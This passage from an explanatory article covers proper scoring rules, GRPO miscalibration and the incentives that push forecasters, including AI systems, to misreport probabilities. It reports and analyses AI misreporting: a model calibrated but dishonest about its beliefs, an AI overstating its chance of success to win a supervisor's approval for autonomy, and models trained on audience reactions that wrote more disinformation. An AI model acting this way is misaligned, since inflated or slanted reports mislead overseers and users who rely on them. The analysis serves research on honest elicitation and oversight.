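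The general case needs a little calculus. Suppose the forecasts in a group are close together, with average m and standard deviation s, and consider a forecast of m + d. As the forecast rises, the Brier reward rises at a rate of about 2(1 − m) if the event happens and falls at a rate of about 2m if it doesn't. The forecast's advantage is therefore about 2(1 − m)d in the first case and −2md in the second. If such events happen with probability p, the average is

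p × 2(1 − m)d − (1 − p) × 2md = 2(p − m)d

This favors higher forecasts when the group's average, m, is below p, and lower forecasts when m is above p. It favors neither when m = p, as it should under a proper score.

The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it doesn't. Dividing by it leaves d/s in the first case and −d/s in the second, with an average of

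p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s

The group's average m has cancelled out. At p = 0.7, the upward push is as strong at an average forecast of 0.95 as at 0.5, so the forecasts keep rising toward 1. If p is below 0.5, they fall toward 0. The factor 2p − 1 is also the slope of the expected reward under 1 − |y − x|, the improper rule that rewards exaggeration. The log score has different rates, 1/m and 1/(1 − m), but the division cancels them in the same way.

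The calculation is approximate because it assumes a tight group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, so the calculation is exact however far apart the two forecasts are. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for large groups and any number of outcomes. In effect, the division replaces the true probabilities with distorted ones, giving less weight to outcomes that would spread the group's rewards more widely. If a tight group is centered on the correct forecast of 0.7, the distorted target is about 0.84. Once the group reaches 0.84, the target is about 0.93. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or move probability between outcomes.

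Experiments closely match this. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, drawing each category's true probability at random between 0 and 1. A minimal model learned to choose a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. With the division, its forecasts moved to 0.99 for categories with true probabilities above 0.5 and to 0.01 for those below. True probabilities above 0.5 average about 0.75, so forecasts of 0.99 should miss by about 0.24. They measured a calibration error of 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

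Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would have a strong effect on cells, using real experimental results. The calibration error was 0.292 when the training method divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%). Two other training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also gave well-calibrated forecasts, so reinforcement learning in general doesn't cause the miscalibration. These experiments used the log score. For the Brier score, they only calculated the training signal, and found the same bias.

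Turtel and colleagues trained a model on real events with a Brier reward. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. Removing the division also led some responses to drift into a mixture of Chinese and English or into gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for that. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with both Brier and log rewards. With either reward, the division made both scores worse but left accuracy about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

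### Five proper rules on the same questions

Once the division is gone, all proper rules favor the same report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times from the same starting point, changing only the rule. Three runs used the Brier, log and spherical scores. The other two used Beta(2,8), which puts most of its weight on decision thresholds at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which concentrates its weight around 0.5.

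They left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's scale. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would have rewarded a compromise between the best forecast and the original model's forecast.

The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026, to be answered using articles published up to January 15. The model gave eight forecasts per question in training and five in testing. In the results below, lower is better for squared error and calibration error, and higher is better for the log score. The ranking column shows the chance that a question that resolved Yes got a higher forecast than one that resolved No.

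| Training reward | Squared error | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

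The test questions resolved Yes 28.5% of the time, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have had a mean squared error of about 0.204. The original model did modestly better than this constant forecast, and training on the Brier or log score roughly doubled the margin. The improvement from Brier training was 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314.

Training a model on a scoring rule didn't reliably make it the best model by that rule. The Brier-trained model beat the spherical-trained model on the spherical score, and the model trained on the Beta(8,8) score came last of the five on that score. Neither result would have been possible if training had found the best policy for each rule. A rule's properness determines which policy is best, but not how close 200 training steps will get to it. Beta(8,8) probably did badly because it hardly distinguishes between forecasts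 far from 0.5, and so provides little training signal there.

The researchers also estimated how much of each improvement came from bias, information and noise. Bias here means forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. As percentages of the original model's squared error, they estimated:

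| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

A negative figure means that noise increased. Under every rule, more than half the gain came from reducing bias, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original. Much of what they learned may therefore have been that most questions of this kind resolve No, and a developer could have made that correction more easily by rescaling the forecasts. The information gain is more interesting because rescaling can't produce it. Brier and log training had almost the same squared error, but Brier training achieved it through more information and log training through less noise. A user who averages many forecasts would probably prefer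 the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes noise, while a user who acts on single forecasts might prefer the log-trained one.

The main comparison used one training run per rule, and chance differences between runs are large enough to change how the rules rank. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log training three times each, the average squared error was 0.1662 for Brier and 0.1651 for log, which reverses the original result. The three Brier runs alone ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The contrast between information and noise also appeared in the repeated runs. Log training again had the lower average calibration error (0.0426 against 0.0655 for Brier), although one log run had a higher calibration error than one Brier run.

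The study also covers only one model, one set of questions and one group of training settings. By the end, the trained models' response lengths ranged from about 360 tokens (pieces of words) to about 2,700. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which built the questions with proprietary software and has an interest in showing that training on them works. That interest is a reason to want an independent replication of the overall improvement, but it has no obvious bearing on which rule did best.

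### A good record and an honest report

None of these training methods uses the model's belief p about how likely an event is. Under a proper score, a forecaster that maximizes the score it expects will report a probability y equal to p. Training instead raises the average score the model actually gets, which is highest when y equals how often such events happen. These two values of y are the same only if the model's beliefs are accurate.

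Suppose an overconfident model believes certain events are 90% likely, but they happen 70% of the time. Training on the Brier score will reward it for reporting 70%. The model might come to believe 70%, in which case its reports are honest. It might instead keep believing 90% and learn to lower its forecasts, which would make it calibrated but dishonest. Both models earn the same rewards, so the training does not favor the honest one.

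Ye and colleagues came closest to identifying where the improvement came from. They saved the articles that their model had found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set. Every model's squared error was lower with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version's squared error was about 0.06 lower. Most of the gain therefore came after the search, but this comparison doesn't separate judging the evidence from stating a probability, the step where a model's report could differ from its belief.

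A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it reports the probability it believes. Bereket and Leskovec caution that a model can give calibrated forecasts without reasoning rigorously about uncertainty in the text before them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalizes it. Decisions would be better evidence. If a model reports 70% but acts when told to act only above 80%, it probably believes the probability is higher than it reported. Researchers could look for this gap by running Smolin and Wilder's tests with stated thresholds on a model before and after Brier training.

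The difference would matter most on questions unlike those in training, such as the effects of a policy in 2040. An honest model would still report what it believed. A model that had learned to lower its forecasts would apply a correction learned from questions about news a few weeks or months ahead, whether or not its beliefs about 2040 were wrong in the same direction.

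## When the forecaster also wants attention, approval or influence

A proper score makes honest reporting optimal for a forecaster that gains nothing else from its report, but many forecasters do gain something else. A pundit gets attention for a bold prediction, an analyst may please a client with an optimistic one, and a company that sells an AI forecaster may train it partly on users' ratings. We can use a simple model to work out how far such an outside goal moves the report and what a designer would have to know to correct it.

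### Why even a small bonus produces some dishonesty

Suppose a forecaster earns w times the Brier reward plus a bonus of b·y, perhaps because readers pay more attention to higher probabilities. Leaving out the terms that its report doesn't affect, its expected payoff is

−w(y − p)² + b·y

The slope of this expression with respect to y is −2w(y − p) + b, which is zero at

y = p + b/(2w)

With w = 1 and b = 0.2, the forecaster overstates every probability by 0.1. If it believes the probability is 0.7, it reports 0.8, which lowers its expected score by 0.01 and raises its bonus by 0.02. Reporting 0.9 instead would raise the bonus by another 0.02 but lower the expected score by another 0.03. If b is negative, the forecaster understates probabilities by the same formula.

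The forecaster always misreports slightly because the expected loss grows with the square of the misreport, while the bonus grows in proportion to it. A misreport of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the expected loss and 0.002 to the bonus. Increasing the weight w on the score reduces the misreport to 0.01 at w = 10 and 0.001 at w = 100, but no finite weight eliminates it.

This result extends beyond the Brier score and linear bonuses. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that when the outside payoff is small and smooth, the misreport is approximately the slope of that payoff divided by the curvature of the expected score, both measured at the honest report. The curvature of the Brier score is 2w everywhere, so the misreport is b/(2w). The curvature of the log score is w/(p(1 − p)), which is larger near 0 and 1, so the bonus distorts reports less there. With the same w and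 b, a forecaster under the log score would overstate a belief of 0.5 by about 0.05 and a belief of 0.95 by less than 0.01.

The formula also applies to training. If a developer adds b·y to a Brier reward, the average reward is highest when the model reports the true frequency plus b/(2w).

A reader who knows b and w can undo the distortion. Under the Brier score, the distortion is the same for every belief, so the reader subtracts 0.1 from the report. This fails only at the top of the scale, where every belief from 0.9 to 1 produces a report of 1. But readers rarely know b and w, and they would need many resolved questions to estimate the distortion from results. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distortion, so a distortion half as large takes four times as many questions to detect.

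### Standing out from the consensus or staying close to it

A forecaster that wants attention may care more about differing from other forecasters than about giving a high number. Suppose the bonus is b·|y − c|, where y is the report and c is the consensus. A forecaster whose belief is above c then reports that belief plus b/(2w), and one whose belief is below c reports it minus b/(2w).

A forecaster who agrees with the consensus gets a lower payoff from reporting its true belief than from reporting any other nearby value. Suppose the consensus is c = 0.6, with w = 1 and b = 0.2, and the forecaster also believes 0.6. Reporting 0.5 or 0.7 pays 0.01 more than reporting 0.6, and every other report between 0.4 and 0.8 also beats the honest one. No forecaster with this payoff would report anything between 0.5 and 0.7, whatever it believes.

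Other forecasters have a reason to stay close to c. An employee may worry about being wrong alone, and people who rate an AI system's answers may find a familiar number reassuring. If the bonus becomes a penalty, −b·|y − c|, the forecaster moves its report toward the consensus by b/(2w) and stops if it gets there. With the same numbers:

| Belief | Report with a bonus for distance | Report with a penalty for distance |
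|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The bonus turns a difference of 0.02 in belief into a difference of 0.22 in the reports, so two forecasters who almost agree appear to disagree sharply. The penalty hides the difference, because every forecaster with a belief from 0.5 to 0.7 reports 0.6.

A reader who understands the incentives loses more information under the penalty than under the bonus. That reader can infer a belief of 0.61 from a report of 0.71 under the bonus, but a report of 0.60 under the penalty could have come from any belief in a range 0.2 wide. If the penalty were on the squared distance, −k(y − c)², the forecaster would report the weighted average (wp + kc)/(w + k), which a reader who knew the weights could convert back into p.

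### Reputation and contests among professional forecasters

Forecasters can have an incentive to conform or to be bold even if nobody sets out to reward either. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) derived both incentives from ordinary career motives. They modeled forecasts of a quantity, such as economic growth, rather than a probability. Each forecaster combines public information with a private signal, and the honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by their precision.

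Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private signal points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%. If market participants assume forecasts are honest, they will infer that her signal was 4%, and they will later judge her talent by how close that signal came to actual growth. She expects growth of 3%, so to look well informed she wants them to infer a signal of 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, which is closer to the public estimate than her honest forecast is.

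If people in the market understand this, they will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium then reveals all of the forecaster's information. They describe an equilibrium in which she effectively says only "high" or "low". If both sources in the example have a typical error of one percentage point, people would take "high" to mean about 2.56% and "low" to mean about 1.44%. She would say "high" whether her signal was 2.1% or 6%.

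In a winner-take-all contest with very many entrants, a forecaster instead gains by moving away from public information, because she would share the prize with fewer people if she turned out to be right. In the contest's equilibrium, the forecaster in the example gives her private signal a weight of 0.618 instead of 0.5 and forecasts about 3.24%. A reader who understands the contest can work out her signal from her forecast, as with the distance bonus, but information lost through the reputation motive cannot be recovered.

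Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combined the two motives and found that forecasts are honest only if the motives balance exactly. The evidence they review on financial analysts is mixed. Chen and Jiang, and separately Bernhardt and colleagues, found that analysts exaggerate their private information, while Jegadeesh and Kim found signs of herding in stock recommendations. Such tests check whether high forecasts tend to turn out too high. They can't establish a motive, because an honest forecaster who overestimates the precision of her information makes the same errors.

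In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani report a laboratory experiment that supports part of the reputation theory. As the theory predicts, people reported truthfully more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. The theory does not predict two other patterns in the results.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that honest forecasting is the best strategy again if the market commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors. A published proper score is the same kind of commitment for probabilities, but it works only if readers and employers use it. If they also judge an AI forecaster by how knowledgeable its answers seem, its developer has a reason to train it to seem knowledgeable.

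### When a high enough report wins approval

Sometimes the person who asks for the forecast gives the forecaster a goal besides scoring well. Suppose an AI system states the probability that an action it proposes will succeed, and a supervisor lets it act alone only if that probability is high enough. A proper scoring rule is used to score the report, but the report also determines whether the system gets approval.

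Lovén and Tarkoma work through a case with the Brier score. The supervisor wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the system on the scale of the score. The expected penalty for overstating a probability is the square of the overstatement, so the system will overstate by up to 0.3 to get approval, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the supervisor sets the bar at 0.4, a system that estimates a 0.15 chance of success will report 0.4 and get approval.

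The supervisor can solve this by setting the bar at 0.7. Approval then makes up for the score a system expects to lose by reporting 0.7 only if the system believes at least 0.4. The supervisor approves exactly the right actions, but the reports are not honest, because a system with any belief from 0.4 to 0.7 will report 0.7. This doesn't matter to a supervisor who only needs a yes or no, but it misleads an insurer or auditor who reads the report as a probability. To set the right bar, the supervisor also has to know how much the system values approval.

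If approval rose linearly with the report, readers could subtract the resulting distortion. But Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a rule, which would approve some bad actions and reject some good ones, is never the best one for the supervisor, as long as approval isn't so valuable that every system would pretend. So a supervisor who uses the forecast to make good decisions also gives the forecaster a reason to distort it.

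### Subtracting what the forecaster gains

Someone who knows the forecaster's outside interest can offset it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain seems likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

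Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.5, the kickback is worth 0.04, and the forecaster earns the Brier reward. If he believes the chance is 0.4, he expects 0.76 from reporting it honestly. If he reports 0.5 instead, he expects 0.75 from the score plus 0.04 from the kickback, or 0.79 in total. The mayor can fix this by deducting 0.04 from his payment whenever she rents the hall. He then expects only 0.75 from reporting 0.5, so honest reporting is again his best strategy.

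Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor can use such a rule without revealing her threshold, by announcing the score and promising to deduct the value to the forecaster of whichever decision she makes. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it, because the forecaster could still guess roughly where the threshold is.

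The repair has two drawbacks. The first is that the mayor may have to pay the expert more to report at all, because if he thinks she will rent the hall anyway, he can keep the whole kickback by saying nothing. Boutilier notes that this problem disappears if the expert can't refuse to take part, and an AI system usually can't.

The other difficulty is finding out what the forecaster's interests are. Suppose the mayor knows the value of each decision to him only to within a range 0.01 wide, and always deducts the midpoint. Boutilier's bound implies that he can gain at most 0.01 by lying. A misreport lowers his expected score by (y − p)², the square of the gap between his report and his belief, so he will misreport by at most 0.1. To halve that limit, the mayor would need to know his interests four times as precisely. The harm to her is smaller than these figures suggest, because he is most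 tempted to lie when his belief is near her threshold, where choosing the wrong decision does her little harm.

A developer who has put the bonus into an AI system's reward knows its value and can remove it. The deduction is much harder to calculate if the outside goal comes from users' reactions or from unmeasured preferences the model acquired in training.

### When nobody knows what the forecaster wants

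In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask whether a designer can get honest reports from AI agents whose preferences are unknown. In one of their schemes, each agent reports its type, a full description of its preferences, abilities and beliefs about the other agents. The designer knows what each type would believe about the others, so an agent that reports a type also predicts the other agents' reports. The scheme scores that prediction with a quadratic rule much like the Brier score, then subtracts from the score whatever an agent of the reported type would gain from the outcome.

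In one example, two agents each have a private signal, H or L. An agent with signal H thinks the other has H with probability 2/3, and an agent with signal L is certain that the other has H. If the other agent reports honestly, an agent with either signal has an expected score 2/9 higher from reporting honestly than from lying. If lying could gain an agent at most 1 outside the score, the designer would multiply the score by at least 4.5, so that the agent could not expect to gain overall by lying.

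Increasing the weight works here because the list of possible types is finite. Even the smallest possible lie lowers the forecaster's expected score by a fixed amount, and the designer can increase the weight until that loss exceeds any gain from lying. This never quite worked in the basic model, where the forecaster could report any probability between 0 and 1 and so could always find a lie small enough to be worth telling.

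The scheme makes the strong assumptions that different types have different beliefs about the other agents, that the designer knows those beliefs, and that rewards have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues argue that unlimited rewards are realistic for AI agents because a larger reward need not cost any money. But a larger reward in training doesn't necessarily make the score influence a model's behavior more than its other goals do. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 would change nothing. The proof shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the prevention of collusion to future work.

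Their other scheme makes two agents compete. Each chooses a number, and the designer wants both numbers to match some true quantity. The designer doesn't know either agent's bias but knows a formula for calculating one bias from the other. Suppose the quantity is 0.6 and the biases are +0.1 and −0.1. Without added rewards, the agents choose 0.7 and 0.5. With suitable rewards based on the gap between their choices, they choose, for instance, 0.61 and 0.59. The scheme is useful if the numbers are actions that take effect immediately. If they are only forecasts, a reader who knows the formula can work out both biases from the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 and correct the forecasts without changing any rewards.

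### Scoring the written reasons as well as the number

Forecasting systems usually give reasons along with a probability, and readers may find the reasons more persuasive than the number. An ordinary score is based only on the probability and the outcome, so a forecaster with an outside goal could report the probability it believes and slant the explanation without lowering its score.

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, built a proper score for text. They tested it on a university course in which students wrote reviews of each other's homework and the instructor reviewed some of the same work. Their method has four steps:

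1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of many answers to one homework problem and lists the points they make, such as a missing step in a proof.
2. For each answer, the model marks whether the instructor's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The frequencies show how common each fault is.
3. The model marks the student's review in the same way.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the two sets of marks.

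One of their rules gives more credit for surprising points. If 20% of answers have a certain fault, a student who correctly identifies it scores 1, one who wrongly alleges it scores 0.375, and one who doesn't mention it scores 0.5. A student with no information expects 0.5 whatever they answer, so guessing gains nothing. These figures use corrected constants, because those in the published formula would reward a student who knew nothing for denying every fault.

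The scores agreed closely with the instructor's marks for the reviews, and they tracked students' overall course grades better than those marks did. But Wu and Hartline assume that a writer either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is. This assumption suits a reviewer with the homework in front of her better than a forecaster weighing uncertain causes. Forecasts also have no equivalent of the instructor's review, because an event's outcome doesn't settle which reasons for expecting it were good. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores might improve language model training, but they did not test this.

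### Training models on an audience's reactions

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience's choices are the whole reward, the case where w is zero. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

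El and Zou trained one version of each model to imitate the messages that won a majority, and another to also predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on new items and had GPT-4o check each message against its source. The table below shows the results for the versions trained on comments as well. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its original version, and the last two columns show how often GPT-4o found misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

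| Task and model | Win rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The best-known result, in the fifth row, is a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is the margin above an even split of wins, and the 188.6% is a rise from a low starting rate. El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the sixth row, Llama gained engagement while its disinformation fell, so higher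 engagement doesn't always require more deception.

Some errors were small. For example, one source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post said 80. The correct figure was in the model's input, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the error, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model internally represented the change as false.

The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales texts from Llama, one written before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This confirms the gain in persuasiveness, but only for one task and one model, and it doesn't show that the false claims caused the gain. The experiment also didn't elicit probabilities, so it doesn't measure the gap between y and p.

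In experiments with human audiences, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The study covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Training for persuasion increased the number of claims and usually lowered their accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points without a significant effect on persuasiveness.

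*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closer to forecasting, because its quiz included questions about future events. Both Anthropic's Claude and human persuaders raised people's accuracy when they argued for correct answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones. Deceptive humans, for example, lowered accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone. These figures measure harm to the audience, but they don't show whether a model with a reason to persuade would misstate its own probabilities.

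Persuasion doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained by reinforcement learning to change another language model's opinion. They became more persuasive partly by giving more information and making better-calibrated statements. Perhaps their audience discounted unsupported claims more than El and Zou's did. If so, the effect of an audience-based reward depends on how well the audience can judge what it reads.

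### The nearest test on stated probabilities

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on probability reports in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They combined a Brier score for a model's stated confidence with a bonus for winning approval to act alone. Their theory predicts that confidence will rise by b/(2w), where b is the weight on autonomy and w is the weight on calibration. They tested 540 combinations of settings using Best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. All five of their hypotheses held up, and the results replicated on two more families of open models. They caution that one of their estimation methods exaggerates the largest effects.

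Best-of-N sampling selects among a model's answers without changing the model. If those answers vary, adding a bonus for high confidence will almost certainly raise the confidence of the selected ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about selection than about whether a model would learn or choose to inflate its reports. The probabilities were also for the success of the model's own actions, not for events in the world.

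No published experiment seems to have trained a model to forecast real events using a reward that combines a proper score with an audience's approval. Researchers could run one by varying b with w fixed and checking whether the stated probabilities shift by b/(2w). They could then use Smolin and Wilder's tests with stated thresholds to check whether the model's beliefs had shifted along with its reports.

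## Why ranking forecasters rewards exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly. A contest, however, rewards only the highest scorer, whatever the margin. A contestant can therefore gain by accepting a lower expected score for a better chance of an exceptionally high score.

Many real competitions reward only the top performers. Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted users' film ratings, and the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

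### How honesty loses on a single question

Suppose two forecasters compete on one question, and the one with the higher Brier reward wins. One forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and expects its rival to report 0.9. If it reports 0.8, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a probability of 0.2. If it reports 0.95, it wins if the event happens, so it thinks its chance of winning is 0.8. Exaggerating lowers its expected Brier reward by only 0.0225. A rival that foresees this has a reason to report more than 0.95, and both reports can keep rising toward 1.

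With more rivals, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Alice earns 0.75 whether or not the event happens. Bob earns 0.99 if it happens, and Charlie earns 0.99 if it doesn't. Each rival's expected reward is only 0.59, but one of them always beats Alice. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1, although her expected reward would fall to 0.5.

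### Wanting both a good score and a win

Most forecasters probably care about their score as well as their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled two forecasters who report on a single event and value both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that each forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than it believes.

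A simplified version shows why. Suppose a forecaster earns w times the Brier reward, plus a bonus b if it beats its rival. The rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happens. If the event happens, the higher report wins, so a report of y wins with probability y. If the event doesn't happen, the lower report wins, so y wins with probability 1 − y. The expected bonus is

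b × [py + (1 − p)(1 − y)]

and the best report is

y = p + b(2p − 1)/(2w)

With w = 1 and b = 0.2, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.74, one that believes 0.9 reports 0.98, and one that believes 0.3 reports 0.26. The bonus for winning pushes each report away from 0.5, whereas a bonus for high numbers would push all three upward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces the same factor, 2p − 1, because in a group of two that division also rewards only winning.

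Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a decision maker can correct for it. In the simplified version, a reader who knew w and b would add 0.1 to the report and divide the result by 1.2. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later result by Lichtendahl and others that, under one model of what forecasters know, the average of exaggerated reports is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging and can use honest reports.

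### Why no fixed rule for picking the winner is enough

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing the winner, meaning one under which the reports and outcomes fully determine who wins, makes a contest strictly incentive compatible.

The proof works by counting. On a single question, with the rivals' reports fixed, each report a forecaster could make has one of four results: it always wins, it never wins, it wins only if the event happens, or it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Among the five reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, at least two must therefore have the same result. A forecaster that believes one of those two probabilities does just as well by reporting the other, so honesty is not its only best strategy. With two questions there are 16 possible results. The number is finite however many questions there are, while the number of possible reports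 is infinite, so some reports must still share a result.

The theorem allows for contests that don't reward lying. If the same person always won, for example, nobody would gain by lying or by being honest. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the lies will be. A contest that chooses its winner partly by lottery can avoid the theorem's conclusion, because a small change in a report can then slightly change the chance of winning.

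### Why the winner may not be among the best forecasters

Rankings can mislead even when every contestant is honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, and each error was equally likely to be too high or too low. In one-on-one comparisons, a perfect forecaster beat one with a typical error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

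The best contestants make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score, so having many of them is much like having one. Less accurate contestants differ more from each other, and in a large group a few will by chance have erred mostly toward what actually happened.

Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions that all have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster then earns a total Brier reward of exactly 75. Aldous estimates that the winning total among 300 contestants would be about 77, which a perfect forecaster cannot reach. A normal approximation gives the other contestants' chances:

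| Error on each question | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 75 | Chance of beating 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74.75 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.0003% |
| 0.10 | 74 | 1 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 0.15 | 72.75 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.23% |
| 0.20 | 71 | 2 | 2% | 0.13% |
| 0.30 | 66 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Someone with an error of about 0.14 has the highest chance of beating 77, and would rank roughly 140th in accuracy among the 300 contestants.

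The paradox depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised the smallest error to 0.15, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though still by less than one might expect. The simulations also assume that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read much of the same evidence and tend to be wrong together, so fewer of them will get lucky when the best forecasters don't. Research that Aldous quotes found that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years after their selection, so they can't have been merely lucky, although working in elite teams may have helped them.

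Luck can still decide a close contest. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes winning a university department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 in average score. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if they lead by more than about 0.02, so the victory was probably luck.

### Contestants who play to win

MacKay's contest also shows how incentives change during a tournament. Forecasters just behind the leader have a reason to make extreme forecasts in the last few games, since they win nothing by finishing second. The leader has a reason to be cautious. When MacKay was ahead with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the second-placed rival had been submitting all along. A leader who copies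 a rival's forecasts cannot fall behind that rival, so a contest can reward imitation as well as exaggeration.

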